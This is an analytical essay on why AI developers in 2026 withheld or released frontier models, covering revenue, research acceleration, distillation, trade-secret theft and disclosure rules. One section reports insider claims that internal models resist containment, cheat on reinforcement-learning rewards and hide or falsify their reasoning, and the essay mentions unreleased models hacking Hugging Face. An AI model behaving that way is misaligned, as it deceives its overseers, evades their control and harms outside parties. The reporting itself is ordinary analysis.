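But Anthropic lost far less than that difference in the spring, because it could use the same chips to serve Opus customers. If a group of chips could produce either 5 million Opus tokens or 1 million Mythos Preview tokens in an hour, either would bring in $125 at the April prices. As long as customers wanted more of Opus than Anthropic could supply, it could earn money from every chip without selling Mythos Preview.

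This stops being true once a developer has spare capacity, or once customers leave for a rival with a better model. Neither happened to Anthropic on a large scale in those nine weeks. A developer can afford a short delay if its lead over rivals lasts longer than the delay. When Anthropic released Fable 5, the model outscored competitors from OpenAI and Google on every benchmark Anthropic reported, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic could therefore still charge twice the price of Opus 4.8, its best public model until then.

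### What rivals still learned

The restriction stopped distillers from querying the model on a mass scale. A distiller can open 25,000 false accounts with a public API, but could not easily pass itself off as one of fifty organisations that Anthropic had picked by name. The Rundown AI, citing Bloomberg, reported that members of a private online group still got into Mythos within days of its launch. Such a breach is a security failure, but a small group is unlikely to collect millions of answers before somebody notices.

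Some of the invited users were rivals of Anthropic. Google, which builds Gemini, was both a launch partner and one of the three cloud companies through which partners could use the model. The terms limited Google to security work, and a large American company has good reason to keep to a contract. But by using the model, its engineers could still judge how good it was better than they could from any benchmark score.

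Rivals without access could still learn from the announcement and the system card that a general-purpose model had made a much larger jump than usual, and on which tests. Anthropic also wrote that the jump had not come from AI speeding up its research, which removed one possible explanation. Rivals could reasonably guess from the high price and the leaked description of a "large, compute-intensive model" that Anthropic had trained a much bigger model and that it had been worth the money. Anthropic kept the details of how to do it secret. The system card describes the training data only in general terms, and *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count and the architecture among the things Anthropic did not disclose about the later Mythos 5.

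By June, partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, which also showed other developers that large companies had a use for such a model. Anthropic disclosed less about the flaws themselves. For those not yet repaired, it published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint computed from a document. Anyone can later check that the document matches the hash, but nobody can read the document from it. This method can prove a discovery without revealing it, but it doesn't hide that a model capable of making the discovery exists.

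In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI had one at about the early end of that range. In the figures Anthropic published in November, OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Cyber scored 61 percent on a test of hacking skills, and Mythos 5.1, released in September, scored 61.7. Each developer ran its own set of tasks, so the scores are only loosely comparable. But Mythos 5.1 improved on the earlier models, so OpenAI had probably matched Mythos Preview by then, at most seven months after Mythos Preview was announced. Chinese developers were further behind, judging by Kimi K3's poor results in the government hacking tests.

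Anthropic's own cheaper models also caught up. Opus 5.5, which the company recommends for everyday work, scored 67.6 percent on the same hacking test with its safeguards off, ahead of Mythos 5.1. By then Anthropic had Mythos 5.2, which scored 76.3 percent.

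## The unreleased research models of 2026: internal use in place of sales

Anthropic let about fifty organisations use Claude Mythos Preview from the day it announced the model. By the autumn of 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had stronger models that no customer could use. Their staff used these models to prove theorems and do research. Sales of other models paid for this work.

A developer that gave up those sales too would need its internal models to make up for the lost revenue. They might do this by speeding up research, producing training data for the next model, or powering products and businesses that rivals can't copy. The evidence is strongest for faster research. In October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had in 2024 and most of 2025, mainly because of AI. But it was also taking in $17 billion a quarter from customers, so a developer evidently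 doesn't have to stop selling to get this benefit.

### What the companies held back

The public has seen these models mostly through their mathematical results. On 10 August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described an "unreleased research version of Claude" that had made progress towards the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The hypothesis predicts where certain zeros of a function lie. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6 percent of them lie there, and Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2 percent.

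Anthropic did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a full proof, but on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released one. According to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages and came with millions of lines of code that let a computer check every step. Mills reported that Alpöge had also used an unreleased research version of Claude, though not necessarily the one from August.

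OpenAI used an unreleased model to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing liquids and gases, as Willison noted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). That same week in September, it put GPT-6 Astra on sale. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that Astra had also produced new results on problems that had been open for decades. Those problems were less famous than Navier–Stokes.

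METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, listed four models that Anthropic had not released in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), according to 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026). One dated from 2022 and may have been the early Claude that Anthropic kept to itself that year. The other three finished training between July and October 2026. The newest, "Model 4", scored 178.6 on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 174.5 for Opus 5.5, which was on sale.

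The 4.1-point gap is fairly small if a point means about the same on both indexes. The best models gain about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's version, so they would gain 4.1 points in three and a half months, or in less than two months at twice the pace. Anthropic may also have sold Model 4 since METR published, because it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 four days later.

Mills's sources described a wider gap. They said both companies had models "far more powerful" than anything they had released. The sources may have been thinking of newer models, or of abilities that benchmarks measure badly. METR's figures suggest that in October Anthropic was still holding models back for months, as developers have long done, rather than for years.

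### The debate inside the companies

Some employees want a much longer delay, or no release at all. Mills's sources said the newest models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. More capable models are also better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning. Researchers used to catch this by reading the model's written reasoning, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide or falsify it. Some insiders think researchers can fix these problems, while others think the companies should stop training new models.

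An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said its responsibility "starts in training" and includes how it uses models itself. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and had already delayed part of a recent model's training to allow for more security. Neither spokesperson committed their company to releasing or withholding its best models.

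Anthropic is right that internal use can be dangerous. Unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face hack, and withholding them from customers didn't prevent it. If a company keeps a model internal because it can't control it, the company also has a reason not to let it do much research. Limiting that research would remove the main benefit that might make up for the lost sales.

### How fast research went at Anthropic

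METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and how much staff used AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the team never tried the unreleased models themselves. But they learned when most employees got access to each model, so they could place unreleased models on the same timeline as those sold to customers.

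| What METR looked at | Pace since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| AECI scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI scores, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Scores including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| All the evidence, for well-specified tasks | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |

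These are wide ranges. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. The overall judgement rests partly on evidence redacted by Anthropic.

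METR was confident that Anthropic had not sped up just by using more compute for training. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. On that estimate, if Anthropic's pace had doubled, it would still have risen by 20 percent without AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

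One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. In informal Slack polls, the company's employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

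A twelvefold gain for each researcher could still fit with a doubling overall. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

1. Models improve through better algorithms and bigger training runs. Suppose algorithms used to supply two thirds of the improvement. If training runs kept growing at the old rate, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
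2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace is proportional to √(labour × compute). To go three times as fast with the same compute, a company needs nine times the labour. To go twice as fast, it needs four times.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour. Cotra's final guess is about ten times, with a lot of uncertainty.

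Ten is close to the employees' twelve, but I wouldn't call that confirmation, because Cotra chose round numbers and the employees voted with emoji.

Thomas Kwa, who also works at METR, has argued that writing more code does not necessarily speed up research by the same factor. If a researcher spends half the day coding and half deciding what to try, even instant coding would only double their speed. A twelvefold gain would require AI to help with most of the deciding too.

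Anthropic's own estimate was slightly lower than METR's. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator, using figures in the private version of the same document. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had in mid-July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

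### How much work OpenAI's agents do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, reported that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours in total than the people. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000.

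OpenAI had an AI system sort the agents' tasks by how long they would take a person and check, where it could, whether the agents succeeded. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

By November, when OpenAI published its second *Research acceleration* post (2026), agents were completing 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, twice the rate in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing complex code for running models. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the median researcher was spending $2,400 a day and the heaviest users up to $23,000.

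A researcher who uses $2,400 of AI a day uses about $600,000 in a year of 250 working days. OpenAI loses that much revenue only if customers would have bought the same capacity, which customers probably would when chips are short.

OpenAI cautioned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with these numbers. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, for example, but the company also had much more compute than a year earlier. It said compute may become a more important limit as AI removes others.

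### How much faster research would have to go

Giving up revenue is expensive because revenue pays for compute. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a flywheel in which better models bring in revenue, which buys more compute. A developer that stops selling its models drops out of this cycle. By Todd's figures, the combined revenue of frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8 times a year in 2026.

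Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 70 for research and 30 to serve customers. If it stops selling, it can move the 30 units to research but loses any compute that customer revenue was paying for. The table shows its new research speed relative to the old one under two assumptions. In the third column, people and compute matter equally, as in Cotra's model. In the fourth, AI agents do all the labour, so labour also depends on compute and research speed is proportional to compute.

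| Units customers paid for | Units left for research | Pace if people do the work | Pace if agents do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.20 | 1.43 |
| 30 | 70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 40 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.53 | 0.29 |

If customers were paying for 60 units, a developer that withheld its model would have to make research 32 percent faster in some other way to make up for the lost revenue, or 75 percent faster if agents do the work. Using the model internally can't provide that gain, because a developer that sells its model can use it internally too. The gain would have to come from moving product staff into research or from no longer preparing models for customers, and neither seems likely to speed up research by 32 percent.

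When research is automated, a developer with patient investors therefore gains more by taking chips back from customers, while one that depends on customers loses more.

At a pace of 0.76, the developer loses nearly three months of progress a year. Preventing rivals from distilling its models probably gains it one to three months, which at best roughly offsets the loss. A developer in the top row gains more than two months a year from the extra chips, in addition to any gain from secrecy.

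Anthropic's revenue from customers exceeded its whole compute bill in the third quarter of 2026, which is a worse case than the bottom row of the table. Its cash reserve could put it in the top row, but only until the money ran out.

OpenAI's records suggest that chips move easily between uses within research. In August it restricted work on Astra for security reasons, and the computing allocated to experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in a week. About 85 percent of the freed computing went to other models. Moving chips from customers to research may be harder.

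### Training data for the next model

A withheld model can also produce training data for its successor. In a January 2025 comment on the forum LessWrong, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that this was much of the purpose of a model like OpenAI's o1. Whenever o1 reached the right answer to a hard problem, OpenAI could remove the dead ends from its reasoning and train the next model on the result. Gwern was mildly surprised that OpenAI had released o1-pro, a version that reasoned for longer, instead of using the compute to train o3.

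The method can work even when the model usually fails. If the model solves a problem in 5 percent of attempts, a hundred attempts have a 99 percent chance of producing at least one correct solution. At 50,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens, the hundred attempts cost $75. A developer could collect solutions to 100,000 such problems for $7.5 million, a small fraction of the billions it spends on research. The next model, trained on those solutions, might succeed half the time and be ready for harder problems.

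OpenAI doesn't seem to have released o1-pro for immediate profit. It sold the model as part of a $200 monthly subscription, and Altman wrote in January 2025 that the company was losing money on these subscriptions because people used them so much. OpenAI more likely wanted to show customers and investors that it was ahead. It announced o3 only two weeks after o1-pro went on sale.

Gwern thought Anthropic had kept a large Opus model private in 2024 and distilled it into a smaller Sonnet model for sale. Amodei later denied that Anthropic had used a larger model to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strategy makes sense whether or not Anthropic followed it, because the developer can sell a model that is cheaper to run, and rivals can distill only that model's answers.

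This way of producing data works best when a computer can check the answers. A developer learns much less from it about what a lawyer or a nurse wants from an AI. OpenAI relied on requests from its API customers to learn that. Internal data can therefore make the next model better at reasoning, but it doesn't replace all the data that customers provide, and it brings in no cash.

### Products and businesses that rivals can't copy

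A developer could earn money by selling what its model makes instead of access to the model. Big Technology argued in July that competition would push developers to do this. It expected five to seven companies at the frontier instead of one or two, including Google, Meta and SpaceX, which don't depend on profits from AI. That much competition lowers the price of access to a model, and the money goes to whoever builds the best products and owns the computers to run them. A company with a narrow lead therefore has a reason to keep its best model for its own products.

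Both companies had already moved in this direction, Anthropic with Claude Code and Claude Design and OpenAI with its expanded ChatGPT app. But in an interview that week, Altman rejected hoarding the best AI, saying, "I want to put that in everyone's hands." He had a commercial reason to reassure API customers, who would not want to depend on a supplier that might cut them off and compete with them. Still, his public promise would make it more embarrassing to change course later.

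Mills's report raised a similar possibility on safety grounds. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026) describes how companies could offer products for science and other fields without giving customers the model's full power. This would reduce leakage, but how much depends on the product. A coding assistant has to show users code, which they can train on, while a program that only reports whether a chemical is toxic reveals much less.

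Some businesses, such as share trading, would reveal almost nothing about a developer's model, because outsiders would see only the trades. Secrecy is even more valuable in trading than in software, because two firms that spot the same mispriced share compete away much of the profit.

Even a very successful trading business might not earn enough to cover Anthropic's compute bill, which was running at about $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. Jane Street, one of the most profitable trading firms in the world, took in $20.5 billion from trading in 2024. Anthropic would need about twice that, and the existing trading firms would be using AI as well. Drug discovery could eventually earn more, but clinical trials take years.

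A developer also knows little about most industries. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes a researcher at a frontier company who said that developers had "vast incentives" to trade with the rest of the world for this reason. Selling access lets thousands of companies find uses for a model that its developer would not have thought of.

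### What AI researchers expected

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including 11 current or former employees of frontier companies. They asked whether companies would publicly release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on factors such as the company or the government.

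| Reasons to keep the model internal | Interviews | Reasons to release it | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping an advantage over competitors | 12 | Need for revenue and investment | 10 |
| Too little compute for both research and customers | 10 | Government intervention | 7 |
| Security, including distillation | 6 | Business model and culture | 6 |
| | | Outsiders can find more uses for it | 4 |
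| | | The knowledge will spread anyway | 3 |

A former employee of a frontier company argued for internal use by guessing that $100,000 of compute might do $1 million worth of a researcher's work. If so, no ordinary customer could outbid the research department. But the company would still have to fund that compute, and a startup founder pointed out that companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to show investors growing revenue.

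One academic predicted a mixture of the two, much like the one Gwern described. Companies would train a large model, withhold it because it was expensive to run and easy to distill, and sell cheaper models distilled from it.

Only 25 of 182 researchers agreed to take part, so the sample was small and not random. Those who did spoke a year before Anthropic's customers were covering its compute costs. The mixed prediction has been the most accurate so far, since both companies now use stronger models than they sell but have kept releasing new ones.

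### Why the company in *AI 2027* withholds, then releases

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, depicts a fictional company that withholds its models to speed up its research. The plot is also an argument about when withholding models is worthwhile.

The company, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. Late in 2026 it releases a cheap version of its Agent-1 model. In January 2027 it has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its progress on algorithms. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 internal, citing the danger of a release, but mostly because it wants the model for research. By March it has Agent-3, which makes progress on algorithms four times as fast.

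In July, rivals release models that come close to what OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-3-mini, which is weaker than Agent-3 and ten times cheaper, and keeps the full Agent-3 for itself. The timing makes sense because OpenBrain protects little by staying out of the market once customers can buy something nearly as good elsewhere, and its newest model is still secret.

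The argument is that a developer should withhold a model while it speeds up research and no rival has a comparable one, then sell a weaker version when rivals get close. OpenBrain has to go only about six months without a major release, which a company with Anthropic's cash could easily afford. This is much more realistic than operating without customers for years.

The real pace of research is fairly close to the scenario's. Cotra reads the METR report as showing that Anthropic's algorithms were improving two to three times as fast as before in October 2026, three months before Agent-2 appears in the story. Cotra also thinks the acceleration could compound, as each model helps to build a better one sooner, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If that happened, a developer would need only enough money for that year. But a company that gave up its customers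 because of such a forecast would be in serious trouble if progress slowed, and most of METR's public evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

### Rivals with research models of their own

OpenBrain benefits because its rivals' research doesn't speed up as much as its own. Suppose a leader is three months ahead and its pace doubles while its rival's stays the same. After a year, the leader has made two years of progress at the old pace and the rival has made one, so the rival needs another 15 months to reach where the leader is now. If both double their pace, the leader is still ahead by three months of progress at the old pace, but the rival can now cover that in six weeks.

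The second case looks closer to the situation in late 2026. Anthropic's research had roughly doubled in speed, and OpenAI's agents were completing twice the share of their research tasks that they had in March. Unreleased models from the two companies each solved a famous mathematical problem within three months of each other. OpenAI also had competition on Navier–Stokes. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working with Alpöge on related problems, and he hastily published their results while accusing OpenAI of misconduct.

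A developer that withholds its model when a rival is that close may protect a lead of only a few weeks, while the rival takes its customers and spends the revenue on chips.

Shareholders make this harder still. Alpöge released the proof the day after Anthropic's shares started trading. An unreleased model can evidently impress investors, but they presumably valued the proof as a sign of what Anthropic would be able to sell. The founders could outvote other shareholders, but a lower share price would make raising money and keeping employees more expensive.

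## Secrets lost without deployment: theft, departing staff and disclosure

When Anthropic and OpenAI solved famous mathematical problems in 2026, they used models that no customer could query, so no rival could distill them. But the people who had trained those models knew how they had done it and could leave to work for someone else. The companies' documents were still worth stealing, and both companies kept telling regulators, investors and the public about their progress.

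Withholding a model does little to prevent any of these leaks. The documented cases mostly involved methods and plans rather than weights. A developer can protect its weights if it is willing to pay for the security, but that security doesn't stop researchers from sharing what they remember.

### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than two thousand pages of confidential documents between May 2022 and April 2023, according to *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. The documents described the computers that train and run Google's models, including Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer.

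Google could have lost these secrets even if it had never released a model. It hoped some of the chip designs would give it an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese company called Rongshu, and in 2023 he founded his own, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

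Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024. They later expanded the case to seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him of all fourteen. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, let the theft convictions stand but threw out the espionage convictions, because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government.

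Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay almost $190,000 in restitution. The fine was $2,500 according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, but $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Ding is appealing his conviction.

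It is unclear whether the theft harmed Google. Ding's lawyer argued that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). Judge Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in a ruling quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. One employee could take documents central to Google's advantage, but nobody has shown that a rival built anything from them. A better-organised thief might have done more with them in the nearly two years before prosecutors brought charges.

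### Why an unreleased model attracts thieves

In their 2025 AI Frontiers essay *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney argue that unreleased models are especially tempting to steal. They put the cost of a frontier training run at close to $1 billion, and export controls are supposed to keep the necessary chips out of China. A Chinese developer that stole a finished model would need neither the money nor the chips for that run. An unreleased model would also be newer than anything on sale, and if it could do AI research, it would help the thief build the next one.

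The essay's cost figure now looks high for the final training run alone, since Kaplan's statement about Anthropic's 2026 models implies closer to $140 million. But a thief would also benefit from the earlier experiments, which cost far more. The thief's advantage might not last long, because the models on sale would probably match one like Anthropic's Model 4 within about four months.

Acharya and Delaney cite two breaches. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers designed models. In July 2025 an employee of DOGE, the American government's cost-cutting office, accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. No one has reported that either breach exposed model weights.

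Developers could do more to protect their models. A 2024 framework from the research organisation RAND rates AI developers' security from level 1, which stops amateurs, to level 5, which stops the world's most capable attackers. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 was in line with level 2. Acharya and Delaney think level 5 would be too expensive for any single company, and that strict security would slow research and put off researchers used to an open culture. Kwon and Casper add that competition discourages such spending, because a company that gets a powerful internal model first can use it to extend its lead.

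Security measures that slow research could cancel much of the benefit of secrecy. A 10 percent slowdown would set a developer back by more than a month each year, while preventing distillation probably gains it only one to three months.

Withholding a model does make its weights easier to guard in one respect, because the developer can keep copies on far fewer machines. Serving millions of customers requires copies on a great many machines, some of them in other companies' data centres.

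### Researchers who change employers

Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left at the end of 2020 with several colleagues, including Tom Brown, first author on the GPT-3 paper. They founded Anthropic the following year. GPT-3's weights stayed at OpenAI, but by 2023 Anthropic was selling a competing model.

Such moves are still common. In June 2025 TechCrunch reported that Meta had hired Trapit Bansal, an important contributor to OpenAI's o1 model. Around the same time, Elon Musk's company xAI lost eight employees to OpenAI and went to court over the departures.

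xAI began by suing one of its first engineers, Xuechen Li, in August 2025. Li had suddenly quit three days after selling about $7 million of company shares, according to the complaint reported in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). xAI said Li had admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, to stealing secrets and trying to cover up the theft.

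A month later xAI sued OpenAI itself, accusing it of poaching staff and encouraging them to bring confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026 because xAI had not pointed to any misconduct by OpenAI. xAI tried again with a complaint that focused on Li, and the judge dismissed it for good in June.

Lin found that OpenAI had asked ordinary hiring questions, such as what Li had worked on before. She wrote that treating those questions as encouragement to steal could make employers liable "any time they inquire about a candidate’s past work" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026). xAI also failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The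 ruling did not settle xAI's separate claim against Li.

The litigator Sarah Tishler explained, in comments reproduced in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*, that federal trade secret law required xAI to show that OpenAI received and used its secrets. This is hard to show when the secret is an idea. A copied file usually leaves a record, but if a new employee suggests an experiment in a meeting, their former employer will probably never hear about it.

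In many places an employer could avoid this problem by making researchers agree not to join a competitor for a while. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, has refused to enforce nearly all non-compete agreements since the nineteenth century. Since 2024 its law has also covered agreements signed in other states. California's courts won't block a move merely because the new job seems bound to involve the old employer's secrets. A developer there can still make staff sign confidentiality agreements and sue over stolen secrets.

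Outside California, a project can use non-compete agreements to stop departing staff from joining a rival straight away. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had agreements of up to a year with some of its British staff. That is longer than any of the gaps between leading and trailing models that researchers measured in 2026, so most of what a researcher knew would be out of date by the end of it. A project that cared mainly about secrecy might therefore protect its secrets better in London than in San Francisco, if enough people would accept the terms.

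Employees can also give away secrets without changing jobs. For example, rivals could learn from Mills's article that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than the ones they sold.

### Why an idea travels more easily than weights

The main idea behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero is to give a good base model problems whose answers a computer can check, and to reward it for getting them right. That idea fits in one sentence, while the model's weights take up hundreds of gigabytes.

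| What leaks | Approximate size | What a rival needs to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a model with 671 billion parameters | 671 gigabytes | Chips to run the model |
| Two thousand pages of technical documents | 6 megabytes | Engineers, chips and time to build something |
| An idea that fits in a sentence | 150 bytes | Researchers, a base model and some experiments |

These sizes assume one byte per weight and 3,000 characters of plain text per page.

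A company can restrict access to the machines that hold the weights and watch for a very large file leaving its network. It has no such control over an idea that can be explained in a sentence. Researchers have to know the idea to do their work, they remember it when they leave, and a rival that uses it can plausibly claim to have thought of it independently.

The rivals that threaten a lead are those close behind, and they already have good researchers, base models and chips. A one-sentence description of a method may be enough for them to make it work, especially if it comes from someone who has seen it succeed. A rival that knows little about AI would get less use from an idea than from model weights, because it would still have to make the idea work.

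Knowing what failed can be nearly as valuable. In the example of the developer with ten ideas to test, even the right idea fails half the time. A new employee who has watched seven of the wrong ones fail elsewhere can steer the developer towards the other three, which saves more than $50 million on average. The employee need not bring a document or describe anyone's method, and might do it just by showing little interest when an idea is proposed in a meeting.

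### What Anthropic redacted and OpenAI published

In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI took opposite approaches to disclosing their progress. METR published its finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could speed up other developers.

A rival could use detailed figures on Anthropic's compute, staff numbers and use of AI to estimate how much extra research a given amount of AI labour produces, or when adding more labour stops helping. It could then decide how to divide its own compute without running an expensive trial.

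Even from the redacted version, rivals learned about Anthropic's recent unreleased models and the newest one's score. METR also credited AI with most of the acceleration, which suggests that a rival should spend more on using AI for research. This was not much of a secret by then, because OpenAI had published figures on how much research its own agents did.

METR's estimate of a factor of two was very uncertain, and the redactions prevented outsiders from examining the evidence behind it. Outsiders had some reason to want to check it, because METR had found that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration.

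OpenAI, by contrast, published a record of its progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which came out on 22 November, gave the loss of its base models on text they had not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. This is the same −log loss that developers use in distillation from text, averaged over many tokens. Perplexity is another way of writing the same number:

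perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives every correct token a probability of 50 percent, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2. At 60 percent, the loss falls to 0.51 and the perplexity to 1.67.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated from OpenAI's figures that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, data and compute, would have suggested a slowdown. Rivals could infer that pretraining could still yield large gains and that OpenAI had probably found better pretraining methods. A developer that had been moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning might well reconsider that shift.

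Rivals don't have OpenAI's code to test their models on, so they can't compare losses directly. But they can check whether their models' loss on their own unpublished code has also been falling faster. If it hasn't, they learn that they are missing something but not what it is, so OpenAI gave away much less than it would have by publishing its methods.

### Filings, announcements and accidents

To sell shares, Anthropic also had to disclose in its S-1 and the amendments what it owed under its compute contracts, which suppliers it depended on, and how much it was paying for short-term capacity. A competitor could use the filings to estimate how much compute Anthropic would have and when, though not to learn how to train Claude. It could also try to reserve chips before Anthropic needed more. SSI is privately held, so it doesn't have to publish any of this, but it also can't raise money from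 the stock market as Anthropic did.

Developers reveal some facts just to get credit for them. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had earned a gold-medal score on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, months before it planned to release a model with that ability. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later, so it can't have learned much from OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's announcement about the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026, more than three months before the company had a proof, was more useful to rivals because it showed them that an unreleased Claude could advance one of the hardest problems in mathematics.

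Accidents can expose a model too. OpenAI's unreleased models hacked Hugging Face, which gave an outside company good reason to investigate them. Rivals then learned that OpenAI had agents that could break into another company's systems.

### What the law requires developers to report

A developer that withholds a model has to tell the public less. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which was signed in December 2025, require a public report on a new frontier model only when outsiders get access to it. Both laws also require large developers to publish a general account of how they manage the risks of internal use, but developers give most of the details to officials in confidence.

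| Rules | Regular reports on internal use | Deadline for reporting serious incidents |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Confidential summary of catastrophic-risk assessments every quarter | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Confidential summary of catastrophic-risk assessments every quarter | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
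| European Union's code of practice | High-level description of safety procedures, with a detailed report only once a model is on the market | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

Kwon and Casper found several gaps in these rules. The state laws require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. Officials receive summaries instead of the underlying test results and have no independent way to check the summaries. A developer can keep changing an internal model between reports, and decides for itself which changes are big enough to disclose. In Europe, it is unsettled when a model used only by its developer counts as being on the market.

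A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials request code, training data and even weights, but they would first have to know that a developer had a model worth asking about. The bill's ban on deploying models that don't comply would apply only once the developer made a model available to others.

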